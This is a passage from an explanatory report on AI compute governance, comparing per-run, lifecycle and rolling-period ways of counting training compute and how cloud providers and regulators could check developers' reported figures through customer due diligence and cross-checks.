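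Analyzing the chips can't produce a lifecycle count, because the cloud provider can't tell which copy of a model a job started from or how much compute went into that copy elsewhere. The ceiling doesn't help either. A customer might rent enough chips for 5×10^23 FLOP and use them to fine-tune an open model that took 4×10^25, which gives a lifecycle total about eighty times the compute billed. The cloud provider therefore has to ask the customer and mostly rely on the answer.

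### Customer checks and their limits

Egan and Heim proposed that a cloud provider complete its checks before a customer's total reached the threshold. They expected this to be simple for large orders, because a customer that wants thousands of scarce chips normally has to negotiate with a sales team. For customers that buy gradually, the system would give warnings at levels such as 50% and 80% of the threshold. A customer that reached the threshold without passing the checks would lose access.

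The cloud provider would record the customer company's registration, its directors, and anyone who owns at least a quarter of it or otherwise controls it. The provider would also ask in general terms what the compute is for and, if the customer resells it, who else is using it. The Commerce Department's 2024 proposal for foreign customers included similar identity checks.

In 2023, Egan and Heim suggested a threshold at about the compute used for GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. They expected few borderline cases, because most customers would be far below or far above it. Companies outside the leading laboratories, such as Thomson Reuters, now have enough chips to pass 10^25 operations in a year.

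A customer that splits its work between cloud companies is harder to detect. Egan and Heim want cloud providers to cooperate, and they ask the government for guidance because American antitrust law may restrict information-sharing between competitors. Private set intersection can help, since it lets two companies find the customers they have in common without showing each other the rest of their lists.

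*Governing Through the Cloud* recommends tracking how fast a customer uses compute as well as the total. For example, a customer might rent 20,000 H100s for 25 days and then move its half-trained model to another provider. At 40% utilisation, it would have used about 1.7×10^25 FLOP, well under a threshold of 10^26. But at that rate it would reach 10^26 in about 146 days, so the first provider has reason to ask what the job is before the customer leaves.

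Erben and colleagues would use the same records to check what developers report. The cloud provider would tell the regulator the type and size of a developer's workloads, and the regulator would compare them with the developer's own figure. Like the rolling sum, this gives only an upper limit on the size of a run.

The main objection is confidentiality. Privacy is part of what cloud companies sell, and they normally look at customers' code or data only with permission, for maintenance, or when the law compels them. Some offer confidential computing, in which the hardware hides a customer's data even from the cloud company. Egan and Heim accept that this makes a customer's stated purpose hard to verify, and they expect industry to strongly resist any scheme that weakens privacy. Reporting chip-hours avoids most of the problem because cloud providers already have that figure, but detailed records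 of how busy each chip is could reveal something about the customer's data.

To limit what information leaves the cloud company, *Governing Through the Cloud* suggests that the company report to the government only when it has reasonable grounds to suspect a violation. Confidential computing may eventually also let a customer prove how much compute a job used without revealing anything else, but the methods for training runs are still at an early stage.

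It is also unclear whether the EU's AI Act lets the regulator demand data from cloud providers, according to Erben and colleagues, and about three quarters of data centers are outside Europe. As a fallback, they suggest that developers voluntarily ask their cloud providers for usage data and submit it as proof of compliance. This would help an honest developer whose figures the regulator doubts, but a developer that had hidden a run would not ask for the data.

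Cloud bills are weakest as evidence for some of the largest developers, because those developers aren't independent of their cloud providers. Google trains models on its own chips, and Microsoft and Amazon have had close financial ties with OpenAI and Anthropic. *Governing Through the Cloud* warns that such partners have unusually strong incentives to collude on false reports, and recommends outside scrutiny and a scheme for whistleblowers.

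Erben and colleagues propose that regulators could also investigate any model that performs much better on tests than its reported compute would predict. This needs no access to a cloud provider's records. But a well-distilled model would also perform better than predicted, so regulators might often question efficient small developers who had reported honestly. A cruder test is to compare the two compute estimates. Erben and colleagues would treat a more than tenfold gap between them as evidence that the developer had broken the rules.

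### The three counts compared

| | Per-run count | Lifecycle count | Rolling-period count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records needed | Plan and logs of one job | Linked records of every stage, private dataset and reused set of parameters | Chip-hours by chip type and date |
| When the answer is known | Usually before the run starts | As a forecast before pre-training, and again with every update | As a forecast from chip orders, then day by day |
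| Likely error | A factor of about 1.4 between the two formulas | The same, plus missing stages and guesses about other companies' models | A factor of up to three if nobody measures utilisation |
| Who can check it | A regulator with the logs, or roughly the cloud provider if the whole run was on its chips | A regulator or auditor with the full ledger | The cloud provider, for its own customers |
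| Near the threshold | The developer can shrink or split the run | One small update can cross it, and the margin of error may cover both sides | The customer moves in and out as old use expires |

Better measurement reduces the table's errors for per-run counts and rolling sums, since someone can always read the chips' own operation counters. The largest errors in a lifecycle count come from missing information. If a developer doesn't know how much compute went into the parameters it started from, measuring its own chips more carefully won't help.

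The timing of notices also depends on whether a model crosses the threshold in one main run or through later updates. Erben and colleagues suggest three notices for a model that will cross the threshold. The developer would send the first when it commits the chips, typically three to four weeks before training, the second after training, and the third once the model is final. This schedule suits a model with one main run. A model that crosses through later updates has no single commitment of chips to trigger the first notice, so they suggest that the developer notify when it commits to a training programme that it expects to cross the threshold within a set time.

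### Using one count to check another

Since each party can calculate a different count, several proposals combine them. Egan and Heim suggest light identity checks for all cloud customers and full due diligence above a compute threshold. *Governing Through the Cloud* sets out a process in which the cloud provider verifies the customer's identity, then collects a declaration of what the chips are for, and then compares the declaration with how the chips behave. If the two don't match, the provider investigates further.

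A rolling sum would work well as the first step of such a process. Egan and Heim add up a customer's compute use without saying when old use should stop counting, and a twelve-month window would settle that. The cloud provider would use the sum to place the customer in a due diligence tier. Customers in the upper tier would have to answer questions about their largest model: its lifecycle total so far, the planned total, the parameters it started from, and any work done elsewhere. The window and these lifecycle questions are inferred from the two proposals, neither of which recommends adding them.

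The cloud provider could then compare the answers with the bill. Take a customer whose rolling sum is 2×10^25 FLOP at its measured utilisation.

- It declares a largest model of 8×10^24. The bill is 2.5 times the model, which is within Egan and Heim's range of two to four, so the answer is plausible.
- It declares a largest model of 3×10^23. The bill is now 67 times the model. The customer may run many small projects or a popular service, or it may be hiding a large model, so the cloud provider asks for a breakdown of its jobs.
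- It declares a model of 4×10^25. The customer must have done some of the work elsewhere, or in an earlier year, or started from someone else's parameters. The cloud provider can't check the figure, but it can ask whether the developer has notified the regulator.

The tier should start well below the threshold for a model. If a customer splits a project of more than 10^25 FLOP between two cloud companies, at least one must supply more than 5×10^24 FLOP, or more than 3.3×10^24 if there are three companies. A tier that starts at a third of the model threshold would therefore catch a split across up to three companies, if the customer does all the work within twelve months.

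Developers could combine counts in a similar way, using the rolling sum to audit the lifecycle ledger. An auditor could check a ledger of jobs against total chip use for the year, as accountants check a company's books against its bank statements. Suppose the chips performed 3.5×10^25 FLOP and the ledger accounts for 3.2×10^25, including experiments and abandoned runs. The gap of 3×10^24 is about 9% of the total, which is within ordinary measurement error. A gap of 1.5×10^25 would be large enough to hide a model above the EU threshold. The check requires developers to log the experiments that the Commission lets them leave out of a model's total. It too is an inference rather than a published proposal, though the itemised reports of Casper and colleagues come closest.

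None of these designs does much about a small company that fine-tunes a strong open model. Fine-tuning with 10^23 FLOP takes only about 70,000 H100 chip-hours at 40% utilisation, or eight chips running for a year. A tier low enough to include that customer would also include a huge number of ordinary businesses, and checking them all would be expensive. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that US financial institutions spent $40.7 billion in 2022 complying with financial crime rules.
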